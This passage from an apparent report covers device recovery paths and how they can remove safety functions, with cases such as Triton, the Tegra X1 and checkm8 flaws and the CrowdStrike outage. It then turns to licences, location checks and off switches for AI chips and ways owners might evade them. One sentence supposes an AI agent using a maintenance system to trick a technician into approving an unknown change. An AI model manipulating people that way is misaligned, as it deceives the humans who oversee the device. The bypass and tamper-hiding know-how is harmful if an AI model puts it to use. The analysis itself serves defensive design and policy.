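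Physical presence can also be one part of the authorisation. If a device requires both a password and a button press, a remote attacker who has stolen the password can't press the button, and a thief who has the device still needs the password.

### Five kinds of reset

People use "reset" for at least five different actions, which have very different effects on a safety function.

| Action | What it erases | What it trusts | Can it remove a safety function? |
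|---|---|---|---|
| Reboot | Running programs, though some memory may survive | The stored firmware, and often the running software that carries out the restart | Only one that exists just in memory, such as a power limit set for the current session |
| Power cycle | Ordinary working memory. It also opens the latches | The stored firmware | Only one that exists just in memory, although any function that needs power also stops while the power is off |
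| Factory reset | Settings and user data, but usually not firmware | The firmware that does the erasing | Yes, if the limit is a setting and the default is looser |
| Firmware recovery mode | The old firmware, and sometimes the settings | The recovery code, plus either the vendor's key or the person at the device | Yes, if it accepts unsigned firmware or a signed version that lacks the function |
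| Debug unlock | Often keys and user data, before it opens the debugging port | Whoever passes the unlock test | Yes, if the function is in software or settings that the port can reach |

Choosing the wrong kind of reset can make matters worse. A factory reset on a robot with malware in its firmware may erase the speed limit the owner set and leave the malware in place. Unplugging a device that has a battery does not cut its power, so anything in its working memory survives.

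These actions require a person on site only if the designer builds in that requirement. The attackers in Poland, for instance, did their factory resets over the network.

### From presence to permission

A designer who treats a button press as permission assumes that a person is at the device and means to approve the change it is about to make. The designer also assumes that only people the owner has let in can reach the device, that the owner allows all of them to make this change, and that the owner has the right to allow it.

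A trusted path supports only the assumption that a person is present. This stops most remote attackers, because someone abroad who has hijacked 5,000 camera posts cannot press the button on each one. But an attacker, or an AI agent with access to the maintenance system, could issue a work order telling a technician to hold the service button for ten seconds. The technician would have no obvious reason to refuse, and would approve a change without knowing what it was.

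Who can reach a device depends on where it is. A data centre has guards and locked doors, but anyone with a ladder may be able to reach a camera post beside a road, and a thief who has taken a robot home can press its buttons for as long as they like. Regenscheid warns that relying on physical presence instead of an administrator's password may be unsuitable in places without strong physical security.

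A rogue technician has a legitimate reason to be at the machine, as do electricians and cleaners. The owner can also require a password or a second person, and keep a log of button presses that the technician cannot erase.

Requiring physical presence does not help when the owner is the adversary, because the owner issues the passwords, keeps the log and can send an employee to press the button. To prevent the owner from changing a safety function, a regulator would need to control part of the authorisation, such as a second key or a signature.

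### Triton and the key switch

In June and August 2017, attackers used malware called Triton against the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. These controllers are separate computers that shut down the process if it becomes dangerous. The US government has attributed the malware to a research institute controlled by the Russian government (FBI, *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)*, 2022).

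The controllers, from Schneider Electric's Triconex line, have a physical key switch. They accept changes to their program over the network when the switch is in program mode, but allow no changes in run mode. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an early analysis of the attack by the security company Dragos, reports that the switch was in program mode while the plant was operating. Each controller also has three processors that vote on every output, so a fault in one can't cause a wrong decision. The voting didn't help against Triton because all three processors run the same program.

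Dragos initially stated that the malware did not rely on any flaw in the product, but Schneider Electric and the US government later found two, described in ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018). One could give an attacker the highest level of access to the controller. The attackers needed more than a key switch left in program mode, but ICS-CERT confirms that the malware could be installed only in that mode.

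CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), which calls the malware HatMan, explains that a compromised controller accepted the attackers' commands whatever the position of the key, so turning the key back would not have removed the attackers. The malware's changes existed only in memory, so a full reset would have erased them. But the operators would first have had to know the malware was there, and a plant may have to stop production before it can safely reset its safety controllers.

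The plant avoided a disaster because the malware had bugs. Several controllers detected an anomaly and put the plant into a safe state, and investigators then found the malware. The FBI reports that the attackers later broke into a file server to find out how the plant had responded.

Yehonatan Kfir of the security company Radiflow says that operators often leave the key in program mode so that engineers can change the controllers remotely instead of walking to the cabinet. He gives no figures. The key's position shows only that somebody was once at the controller, perhaps months ago. If engineers need ten hours of programming a year, leaving the key in program mode all year gives attackers 8,760 hours instead of ten.

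Schneider Electric advises locking the cabinets, never leaving the controllers in program mode, and showing operators an alarm whenever the key switch is set to program mode. The FBI also recommends regular audits of the physical keys. These measures depend on people continuing to follow them, so a designer might prefer permission that expires automatically, for example with a timer that returns the controller to run mode after 30 minutes.

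Industrial robots have an even stricter rule for service work, which allows a technician inside the fence to move the arm only while present and holding an enabling switch in its middle position. The arm moves at reduced speed, and it stops if the technician lets go or squeezes hard, as a frightened person might.

### Google's Chromebooks

Google's Chromebook laptops accept physical presence as permission to change their startup code, but make the process slow and difficult for an intruder. The first code a Chromebook runs is in flash memory, and a write-protect signal stops software from changing it. On older models, a screw inside the case controlled this signal. *Write protection*, a page from Chromium, the open-source project behind ChromeOS, explains that the goal was to require extended physical access and considerable effort.

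On newer models, a security chip controls the signal. According to Chromium's *Google Security Chip (GSC) Case Closed Debugging (CCD)*, the user first puts the laptop into developer mode, which erases its stored data, and then has to press the power button several times over the next five minutes. By default, the chip also wipes the laptop's TPM. The unlocked state survives a reboot but not a loss of power.

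Unlocking a Chromebook this way therefore takes more than a minute alone with it, and the owner will notice that the data is gone. Someone who opens the case and removes the battery can skip developer mode and the button presses. The TPM wipe is a separate setting, so it should still happen.

Despite its name, a "factory" reset of the security chip's settings makes every debugging function available and permanently disables write protection. An ordinary reset restores the safe defaults. Some newer models also check the first code they run at each start, and the user can suspend that check for 15 minutes. Chromium warns that suspending the check does not repair bad firmware, so a user who has installed an image that won't start still needs an external programmer, a device that writes directly to the flash chip.

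Google's team chose not to make the firmware permanently read-only because they believe that people who buy a device own it fully and should be free to run whatever software they want. This is a good argument for a personal laptop, where the person who removes the protection also takes most of the risk. It is weaker for a school's Chromebook, since the pupil who has the laptop every day doesn't own it. The school can set a policy that blocks unlocking.

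The argument is weakest for a robot that works near people, because they would be the ones hurt if the owner removed its speed limit. Erasing user data wouldn't deter the owner, who can back it up first. Unlocking would have to erase something the owner needs and can't restore, such as the key the robot uses to prove to a customer that it has approved firmware. Some tamper sensors similarly erase keys when someone opens the case.

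### Flaws in ROM recovery modes

Many chips have a recovery mode in ROM that accepts firmware over USB when the flash contains nothing usable. The ROM code is supposed to check the firmware's signature before running it. But it has to process USB messages first, and a bug in that processing may let someone with a cable run unsigned code.

In April 2018, researchers disclosed such a flaw in NVIDIA's Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch games console. Nintendo had sold nearly 18 million consoles by then, and no update could repair them. Nintendo could only put corrected chips in new consoles. Owners of the older consoles could run any software, including pirated games. The same processor was in the Jetson TX1, a module NVIDIA sold for robots and drones.

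In September 2019, the pseudonymous researcher axi0mX published checkm8, which exploits a similar flaw in iPhones from the 4S to the X. The exploit requires a cable, lasts only until the phone restarts, and does not by itself reveal the user's passcode. Apple could not fix the flaw in phones it had already sold.

A temporary effect is useful to an owner who wants to hide tampering. The owner of a robot with such a flaw could start it without the speed limit each morning and restart it normally before an inspection. The inspector would then find only approved firmware, and attestation would confirm it.

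A remote attacker can't plug in a cable, but a robot's main computer may already have a permanent USB connection to the motor controller's recovery port so that it can install updates. Malware on the main computer could then exploit the flaw without anyone touching the robot. Requiring a jumper to be in place before recovery mode starts would prevent this. The owner could still fit the jumper, so a robot with this kind of flaw also needs a speed limit in a separate component.

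### The CrowdStrike failure

Requiring a person on site slows attackers, but it also slows repairs. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update to its Windows software. The journalist Emma Roth describes it as a kernel-level update, and Microsoft estimated that it crashed 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but most computers that had installed it crashed at every start before they could download the correction.

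On most of the 8.5 million computers that crashed because of CrowdStrike's faulty file, someone had to start the computer in a repair mode and delete the file. If the disk was encrypted, they usually also had to enter a 48-digit recovery key. At 15 minutes per machine, repairing all 8.5 million would take over 2.1 million hours, or more than 1,000 years for one full-time technician. Many thousands of people worked on the machines at once, and some machines recovered after repeated restarts, so over 97% of the affected systems were back online by 25 July 2024, according to CrowdStrike.

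The recovery key prevents a thief from using the repair mode to read or change the disk. During the outage, it mostly delayed legitimate repairs, especially for companies whose lists of keys were on servers that had also crashed.

Microsoft has since added ways to repair Windows with less work at each machine. Cunningham (2025), in *New Windows 11 build adds self-healing “quick machine recovery” feature*, describes the first, quick machine recovery, as part of an effort to prevent another such outage. After several failed starts, the computer enters its recovery environment, connects to the internet and looks for a fix from Microsoft. If it finds one, it installs it and restarts. According to Microsoft's *Quick Machine Recovery in Windows*, the feature is for known, widespread problems, and users have to fall back on the older recovery tools if Microsoft has no fix.

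*Scalable Windows Resiliency with new recovery tools* (Vargas, 2025) reports that by November 2025 the feature was generally available and on by default in Windows 11 Home. On computers that organisations manage, an administrator has to enable it. Many of the machines that crashed in 2024 belonged to organisations, so the benefit in another such outage would depend on how many administrators had already enabled it.

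Another feature, point-in-time restore, returns a computer to an earlier state stored on its own disk. Microsoft announced its general release in a notice to administrators dated 23 June, *Point-in-time restore for Windows is generally available* (2026). Campus Technology's *Point-in-Time Restore Now Generally Available for Windows 11* (2026) reports that it works on the Home, Pro and Enterprise editions from version 24H2. In the preview that Vargas describes, only someone at the computer could start a restore, and they had to enter the recovery key. Windows kept the stored states for at most 72 hours. A restore also brings back old passwords, certificates and keys, and removes any security fix installed after the chosen state was saved.

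Microsoft has introduced cloud rebuild for computers that need a complete reinstallation. Huculak (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s Cloud Rebuild for Windows 11 finally solves one of the most* that the feature downloads Windows from Microsoft's servers, so the user doesn't need a USB recovery drive, even if the computer won't start normally.

All three features repair Windows, not the firmware beneath it. Quick machine recovery also lets Microsoft change a computer without anyone at the machine approving that particular change. A robot's designer could require physical presence only for changes that weaken a safety function. The robot might accept a lower speed limit over the network but raise the limit only while someone holds down a button. The owner of 500 robots could then slow them all down within a minute but would have to send someone to each one to speed it up again.

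This rule is easy to apply to a number such as a speed limit but much harder to apply to new firmware, because the robot cannot determine whether thousands of changed bytes make its braking worse.

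## Remote limits and off switches in AI chips

A limit meant to bind a device's owner has to depend on a key or signature that someone else controls. Governments want such limits mainly for AI chips sold abroad. The United States restricts sales of its most advanced chips to China, but a buyer in a third country can pass them on. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a study from a Georgetown University policy research centre, says this indisputably happens, although nobody knows how often. NVIDIA dismisses the known cases as insignificant, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

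### Four kinds of control

Proposals for limits that stay in force after a chip is sold are often called hardware-enabled mechanisms. They differ in what they do and in what they require to work against an unwilling owner.

| Control | Firmware | Clock | Network | Enclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Signs a challenge with the chip's own key | The server that asks does the timing | Needed for every check | Protects the key |
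| Expiring licence | Checks the licence, counts use and halts the chip | A counter of use, or a trusted clock if the licence ends on a date | Not needed if someone brings the licence to the chip | Protects the counter and the halting circuit |
| Workload rule | Measures what the chip computes and refuses what the rule forbids | A counter of operations | Needed between chips if the rule covers a whole cluster | Surrounds the chip, its memory and whatever checks the rule |
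| Remote off switch | Obeys a signed command to stop | None for the command itself | Needed for the command to arrive | Protects the receiver and the halting circuit |

The owner can defeat a simple off switch by unplugging the network cable, because the command to stop then never arrives. A more robust design, such as the authenticated watchdog, in practice gives the chip a short-term licence to run and stops it unless the licence keeps being renewed.

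*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes combining the controls in chips that switch themselves off or limit their functions if they move to an unauthorised area. It presents this as a way to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, not as a replacement for export controls.

### Locating a chip by the speed of light

The usual proposal for location verification measures how long a chip takes to answer. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a nonce, which the chip signs and returns. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers after *t* seconds is at a distance of at most

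*d* = *ct*/2

where *c* is about 300,000 kilometres per second. Suppose a company has bought chips for a data centre in Singapore, and a landmark there receives an answer after 6 milliseconds. The chip is then no more than 900 kilometres away. Mainland China is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore at its closest, and an answer from there would take at least 13 milliseconds.

A slow network makes a chip look further away than it is, which can cause a false alarm but can't hide a smuggled chip. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the method does not reveal a chip's exact position or the data it processes. GPS would be a poor substitute because its signals are too weak inside data centres and are easy to fake.

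To cheat, a smuggler could extract the chip's key, as TEE.fail did with Intel processors, and install it in a computer near the landmark. The smuggler could also leave the chip disconnected. The landmark would then receive no answer, just as it would if the chip were broken or in storage.

For this reason, CSET recommends physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. Its researchers judged the methods by verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. They found these timed checks, or "pings", more robust than inventory software and than inspections by post or video. Pings also cost less than physical inspections and scale better as the number of chips grows.

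According to the study, location verification is likely to generate leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but its shortcomings have had too little attention. The study recommends letting companies try different methods before the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export controls, decides whether to require a particular one. It also recommends that a single body know where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, and that an independent organisation run the servers.

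There are few estimates of what location verification would cost. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by the think tank IAPS, estimates that setting up a software system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million. Other publications repeat this figure, so they are not independent estimates. CSET describes the cost as feasible but "non-trivial".

### Offline licensing, step by step

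Offline licensing would stop the chip as well as report a problem, which is all a location check does. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) presents a minimal design that a maker might add to existing chips through a firmware update. The licence is a small file, so an owner can load it onto a chip that has no internet connection. The regulator signs each licence, which has its own number and permits one named chip to run for a certain number of clock cycles.

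After secure boot, the chip does the following:

1. It looks in its storage for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that its number is higher than that of any licence already used, that the allowance is plausible, and that the regulator's signature verifies.
3. It records the licence number in secure memory and adds the allowance to a counter.
4. It works normally and subtracts each clock cycle from the counter.
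5. When the counter reaches zero, it halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it asks for one and refuses to compute.

The example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip that runs at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use them up in just under eight days.

Counting cycles avoids the need for a trustworthy calendar clock, which an owner might set back. But an allowance measured in cycles doesn't run down while the chip is off, so an owner who expects trouble could save up licences. Petrie suggests that the regulator could require the chip to attest that it has used its earlier licences before it receives more.

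The record of used licences is harder to protect. If it is in ordinary flash memory, the owner can restore an old copy and reuse a licence. Fuses prevent this, but Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. With 50 fuses and a working life of five years, each licence would have to last more than 36 days. The chip also loses the rest of its licence when the power goes off, so 50 power cuts could use up all the fuses.

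Petrie's alternative needs no record. Each time the chip starts, it produces a request with a new nonce, and the regulator signs it. However, the owner can't restart a chip without an answer from the regulator.

Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and that a more robust version would take six months. Public documents suggest that NVIDIA's H100 has the necessary secure boot and anti-rollback, but they don't specify how much secure memory it has left. The design leaves the chip open to physical attack and relies on such attacks being expensive to repeat on thousands of chips.

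Companies that already own chips have a strong incentive not to install the update. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of permission to buy more chips. The update must also raise the minimum firmware version, or the owner could go back to firmware without the licence check. The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so the chip maker could replace the key in any later release, and the regulator would control the chips only as long as the maker cooperated.

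### The guarantee processor and its rules

Petrie and colleagues call the auxiliary processor in their flexHEG enclosure the guarantee processor. It sits between the AI chip and everything outside, where it can read the instructions and data passing in either direction. It could add up the computation that many chips use to train one model and stop the training at a limit. It could also require safety tests during training, or release a model only in encrypted form.

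The owner might set these rules to reassure customers. At the other extreme, a group of governments might set them, and a quorum would have to agree to any change. Petrie and colleagues leave this choice open. They want the whole design to be open source so that rival states can inspect it, but inspection does not settle who should hold the keys that sign new rules.

The guarantee processor could require regular firmware updates, for instance every three months, and block the AI chip if one did not arrive. This would stop an owner from keeping an old version with a known flaw or a looser rule. It would also turn the update system into an off switch, since anyone able to withhold updates could stop every chip within three months.

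Rules about the amount of computation need frequent changes because developers keep finding ways to do more with less computation. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that a developer could also train a large model, keep it private, and use it to teach a smaller model that stays below the limit.

Ansari compares the guarantee processor with two other ways to meter a chip. One reuses the H100's existing performance counters. This is the cheapest option, but the counters are designed for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware. The other, also by Petrie, spreads thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, each of which can halt a piece of essential circuitry. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for defences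 against glitching and side-channel attacks. A guarantee processor is easier to protect because it is in one place, but it is also a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari reviewed the literature from 2022 to 2026, merged overlapping proposals into 20 mechanisms, and rated each on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". When sources disagreed, he took the more cautious rating. The table shows the mechanisms most relevant to limits after a sale.

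| Mechanism | Rating | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable | Takes many people and can't be continuous |
| Location checks by signal delay | Near-term in software | Strong tamper resistance still needs research |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires research and development | No working prototype |
| Off switches built into the chip | Requires research and development | New hardware takes years to design and to replace older chips |
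| Remote disablement | Requires research and development | Politically speculative, because importing states would object |
| Limits on links between chips | Speculative on the chip itself | New training methods need less communication |
| Joint approval of training runs | Speculative | No prototype, and no plan for a party that fails to respond |

The mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and another four years before enough chips have it. By then, countries that now import advanced chips may be able to make their own.

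The ratings summarise other people's writing, and Ansari did not test any hardware. He and Petrie apply different standards, which is why the ratings seem to conflict with Petrie's estimate of six months. Petrie's firmware would stop an ordinary company from using smuggled chips, while Ansari asks what would withstand a state that has the chip in its own laboratory. Even then, he doesn't think a treaty needs perfect resistance. It may be enough for an attack to leave traces that inspectors can find, as with the seals and records that nuclear inspectors use.

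### The case for an off switch

The argument for an off switch depends on four premises. Chips must be important enough that controlling them limits what their users can do. Some chips must be beyond the reach of ordinary enforcement after they are sold. Removing the switch must cost more than the chip is worth to the person doing it. Whoever controls the switch must use it when, and only when, they should.

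Large AI models still need large numbers of advanced chips, which supports the first premise, though more efficient methods weaken it over time. The documented smuggling supports the second. In *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer prefers better checks on customers and resellers, closer monitoring of cloud services and more diplomacy. These would reduce smuggling but would not help with chips that have already gone missing. No feature of the chip can settle the fourth premise, which is about institutions.

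NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining was an unintended test of the third premise. In 2021, when demand from miners had left gamers short of graphics cards, NVIDIA began selling cards that roughly halved their speed when they detected Ethereum mining. The limit relied on checks between the driver, the chip and its firmware. Within weeks of the first sale, NVIDIA published a test driver that removed the limit from one model. It withdrew the driver, but copies stayed in circulation. In May 2022, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of the restricted cards.

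Many users wanted to remove this limit, and one successful bypass worked for all of them. In the formula for the cost of attacking a fleet, *F* + *nc*, the cost *c* of bypassing the limit on each additional card was close to zero. Owners of AI chips with an off switch would have much more money at stake.

The limiter is still a better test of workload rules than of licences. It had to distinguish mining from other work, so miners could try to disguise their programs as other work. A licence check ignores what the chip is computing, which, as Petrie notes, probably makes it simpler to build than the mining limiter. The mistaken driver release is more directly relevant to licensing, because one signed release without the check would unlock every chip that accepted it. Anti-rollback can later block that release, but only on chips whose owners install the next update.

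### The case against

In August 2025, NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., rejected remote limits and off switches in AI chips in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He argued that a kill switch would be a permanent flaw and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. His objection combines several claims, which apply more strongly to some designs than to others.

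One claim is that somebody will steal the regulator's key. In offline licensing, a thief could use it to issue licences to smuggled chips but couldn't stop other people's chips, because there is no stop command. Petrie proposes that several regulators sign each licence, perhaps two out of three. Suppose that each year, each regulator has a 1% chance of losing its key to the same thief and a 1% chance of going out of service, and that all these events are independent.

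| Signatures required | Chance that the thief can issue licences | Chance that renewals stop |
|---|---|---|
| One regulator | 1% | 1% |
| All of three | 0.0001% | About 3% |
| Any two of three | About 0.03% | About 0.03% |

Requiring all three signatures makes theft very unlikely but lets any one regulator stop every chip. Requiring two of the three protects against both dangers, as long as the regulators don't share the same software or answer to the same government.

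NVIDIA's firmware signing key already gives it comparable power. Someone who stole the key could sign an update that disables GPUs, but each owner, or an attacker who broke in, would still have to install it. An off switch that worked without the owner's consent would remove that obstacle. NVIDIA's objection is therefore strongest against a stop command that takes effect immediately and weakest against a location check, which can't shut down a chip.

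Even without a theft, every chip could stop as its licences ran out if an attacker or a political dispute shut down the licensing service. Reber lists medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the uses of NVIDIA's GPUs. The licensing proposals concern data-centre chips, most of which belong to large companies, but a hospital may depend on such a company's servers. Storing four licences of eight days each would let a server run for about a month after renewals stopped, which would allow time for repairs, but a smuggled server could run for just as long.

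Ansari describes a version of offline licensing from the research organisation RAND that would cut an unlicensed chip's performance to 1% of normal instead of stopping the chip. A 30-day training run would then take more than eight years, while a light task such as monitoring equipment might continue.

Buyers' lost trust is harder to restore than a disabled server. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA in the summer of 2025 over possible "tracking and positioning" functions in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. *Nvidia warns of disaster*, a reposted news article, quotes the regulator as also alleging that the chips could be shut down remotely. NVIDIA denied this and published a statement in English and Chinese within about a week. No evidence of a hidden switch has become public, but the episode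 supports NVIDIA's point that suspicion alone can damage trust in a supplier. A law that required a real switch would confirm the suspicion.

The proposers would answer this objection by making the mechanism public and sharing control of it. Under Petrie and colleagues' proposal, all parties could audit the design, and several governments might have to approve any rule change. Ansari thinks engineering can't fully remove the objection, because a few chip-producing countries would still have power over everyone else's infrastructure. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, work with the consent of the states they inspect and can't switch off a reactor from abroad.

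NVIDIA also cites the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while keeping the ability to decrypt them. Researchers found serious flaws in it. The comparison is a fair warning about central keys and official designs that few outsiders have tested, but it fits less well on privacy, since an off switch doesn't need access to the owner's data.

False triggers are the most ordinary risk. If 10,000 chips renew their licences every week and one renewal in 100,000 fails, about five chips a year will stop when they shouldn't. A large training run may need all its chips at once, so each failure could interrupt the whole run. Petrie's defence against tampering with the counter adds to the risk. The chip would compare several readings and throw away its remaining allowance if they disagreed, so a faulty sensor could have the same effect as an attack.

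Workload rules would probably cause more false alarms. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy in tests where nobody tried to deceive them. If the error rate were the same for permitted and prohibited jobs, a rule based on such a classifier would wrongly stop about 50 out of every 1,000 permitted jobs.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress has so far chosen to pursue tracking. When Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist, described his plans in May 2025, he wanted rules both to locate chips and to prevent unlicensed ones from starting, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. The Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced that month with Foster as a cosponsor, covers only the first aim. As Infobae notes, it would let officials find out where a chip is but not disable it. (A separate US bill from July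 2026 is about shutting down AI models and does not concern chips.)

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026) quotes its main provisions in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on the advanced chips the Act covers when they go abroad. The mechanism could be hardware, firmware or software, but periodic audits at the buyer's site would also qualify, so the law might not change the chips. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that an owner could move smuggled chips before a predictable audit.

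The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill that same month and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies to such objections that working prototypes already run on H100 chips. It also argues that the industry's demand for proof on a global scale before deployment is impossible to meet, because only deployment could supply that proof.

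In November 2026, Foster told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA representatives had privately told him chip tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that he described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster, who wants the bill to pass, is the only source for this account. He acknowledged that the representatives never put it in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm it.

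On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that neoclouds (specialised companies that rent out AI computing power) outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that NVIDIA will also inspect sites in person. NVIDIA has not announced any penalty for customers who refuse. If the software works for customers who install it as asked, that would show that tracking is practical, but not that it works against an owner who tampers with the software.

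By then, the bill was part of the negotiations over the annual defence bill. On 23 November, Tom Cotton, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, called on Congress to pass it, according to Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026), in *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to its inclusion, which was the last approval needed from lawmakers. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said that the bill had changed little. The final text was not yet public, and Congress still had to pass the defence bill.

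Foster plans to return to his other aim in 2027 with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. Each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. Congress would then have to decide who issues the licences and what happens to a chip when its renewal fails. The Chip Security Act does not address these questions.

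## Lockdown or maintainability: should the recovery path be kept?

A chip that stops because its licence renewal failed by mistake needs a way back into service, and so does a robot whose maker has shipped faulty firmware. The recovery path might be a spare copy of the firmware, a repair port, a remote hub or a button inside the case. An attacker or the owner may be able to use the same path to remove a limit, so a designer can reasonably argue for leaving it out.

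### The case for sealing the device

The argument for sealing goes like this:

1. Attackers can abuse every recovery path.
2. Abuse can remove the safety function.
3. The maker should therefore leave the path out.

There is good evidence that attackers can abuse recovery paths. The Tegra X1's USB recovery mode ran unsigned code, and the attackers in Poland did their damage with factory resets and firmware updates. The best reply to the argument for lockdown is that attackers can abuse the ordinary update route too. A maker that closes the repair port but still sends out signed updates has kept a route that can change every device at once, whereas someone using the port has to visit each one. To be consistent, the maker would have to give up updates as well and put the safety function in ROM or a circuit.

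The second premise is true of a recovery path that accepts any firmware. But a path that can only restore a write-protected golden image brings back the version with the speed limit. That version may have an old flaw that an attacker can exploit, but the recovery itself doesn't remove the limit. New firmware also can't remove a maximum that a separate relay enforces. A designer can therefore make the premise false by putting the limit where the recovery path can't change it.

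Even if both premises hold, the conclusion follows only if the sealed device is safer overall. Sealing helps an attacker who only wants to destroy the device, because one successful attack is enough when there is no recovery path. Regenscheid warns that an attack on firmware could leave a system permanently inoperable or in need of reprogramming by its original manufacturer.

Sealing may also lead owners to bypass the safety function. A warehouse manager with a dead controller and a backlog of orders may fit an unapproved replacement that has no speed limit. Any estimate of how often this would happen is a guess, but ISO 13849-1 already requires designers to minimise the motivation to defeat a safety function.

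The argument for lockdown is strongest when the function is simple and the machine is safe when switched off. A stop button wired to the motor drives has no firmware to update, so sealing it costs little beyond the price of a new part when a contact wears out.

### The case for keeping a path

Opponents of lockdown argue that people will find flaws in the firmware, that the vendor may lose its keys or go out of business, and that a safety function nobody can repair will eventually fail too. They conclude that sealing a device doesn't keep it safe.

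Defenders of sealing can answer the first premise by proposing code small enough for engineers to prove correct. This may work for a few hundred lines, but it is much harder for a whole recovery system like CIDER, which has 23,000 lines. Even the small boot code in the Tegra X1 had a flaw that no update could repair.

They can also accept that there will be flaws and replace the hardware. Baker and colleagues list the possible need to replace insecure chips among the drawbacks of relying on security features in AI chips. Replacing 10,000 accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $300 million. Until the new ones arrived, the owner would have to run the flawed chips or leave them idle.

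A vendor can answer the second premise by naming a successor who can sign firmware if the vendor can't, but only if it arranges this while it still has staff and money.

Some failed devices can stop safely, which is the usual answer to the third premise, but others can't. A sealed robot that brakes and never moves again hurts nobody, while a ventilator has to keep working. Some faults also don't stop the machine. The robot that braked half a second late after an update would keep running, and if nobody could change its firmware, it would brake late until its owner scrapped it.

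### When the vendor disappears

In December 2024, the American company Embodied announced it was closing after a funding round failed. It made Moxie, an $800 robot that talked with children. The robot relied on language models it reached through the company's servers, so Embodied warned customers that Moxie would stop working once the servers shut down. Most customers could not expect a refund.

Later that month, Embodied said it would send the robots an update that let them connect to a server the owner ran at home, using open-source software called OpenMoxie. Owners had to install the update while the company's servers were still running. The plan therefore depended on Embodied still being able to produce and distribute firmware its robots would accept, even though it was out of money.

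Devices can also stop working because a solvent vendor ends the service they depend on. In May 2016, Nest, then part of Google's parent company, shut down the service for the Revolv home-automation hub, whose maker it had bought, and the $300 hubs stopped working.

A pump controller that needs boot tickets from its maker's server could stop working if the company closes, as a toy could, but with more serious consequences. The maker can prepare by signing a final release that lets each owner install their own key, and leaving it with a trustee to publish if that happens. However, anyone who stole the release from the trustee could unlock every device early, and owners could use it to remove safety limits. For a robot that works near people, the final release should therefore unlock the main computer but leave the speed limit in a separate processor that the release can't change.

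### Seven designs between the extremes

Most practical designs keep a path but restrict who can use it or what happens when they do.

| Design | Adversary it stops | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor signature only | Owners and remote attackers, who can't sign firmware | The vendor closes or refuses to sign a repair, or a thief uses its key against every device |
| Owner approval only | A vendor that wants to force a change on the owner | The owner removes the limit, or someone with the owner's password does |
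| Vendor and owner together | A thief or insider with only one of the two keys | Either party blocks an urgent repair, or both agree to remove the limit |
| Several key holders, such as any three of five | One or two corrupt or coerced holders | Holders respond too slowly, or three of them answer to the same government |
| Physical presence | Attackers abroad, and software on the machine | The owner, a thief or a deceived technician opens the path, and large fleets take weeks to repair |
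| Enforced delay | An intruder who can't stay unnoticed for long | Genuine repairs wait too, and the delay achieves nothing if nobody reads the warnings |
| Unlocking with a penalty: the device erases secrets or disables dangerous functions | A thief who wants the data, or an owner who needs what the device gives up | An owner who doesn't need it unlocks anyway, or a mistake destroys something valuable |

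With an enforced delay, a device that receives a valid request to loosen a limit warns the owner and the vendor, then makes the change 48 hours later unless one of them objects. The device should count the hours with a timer that ordinary software can't change, or an intruder could move the clock forward. Requests to stop the machine or tighten a limit should take effect at once.

Delay is less useful against honest mistakes. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes. If every computer had waited two hours to install it, none would have crashed in those 78 minutes to reveal the fault. So a few computers have to install an update first while the others wait.

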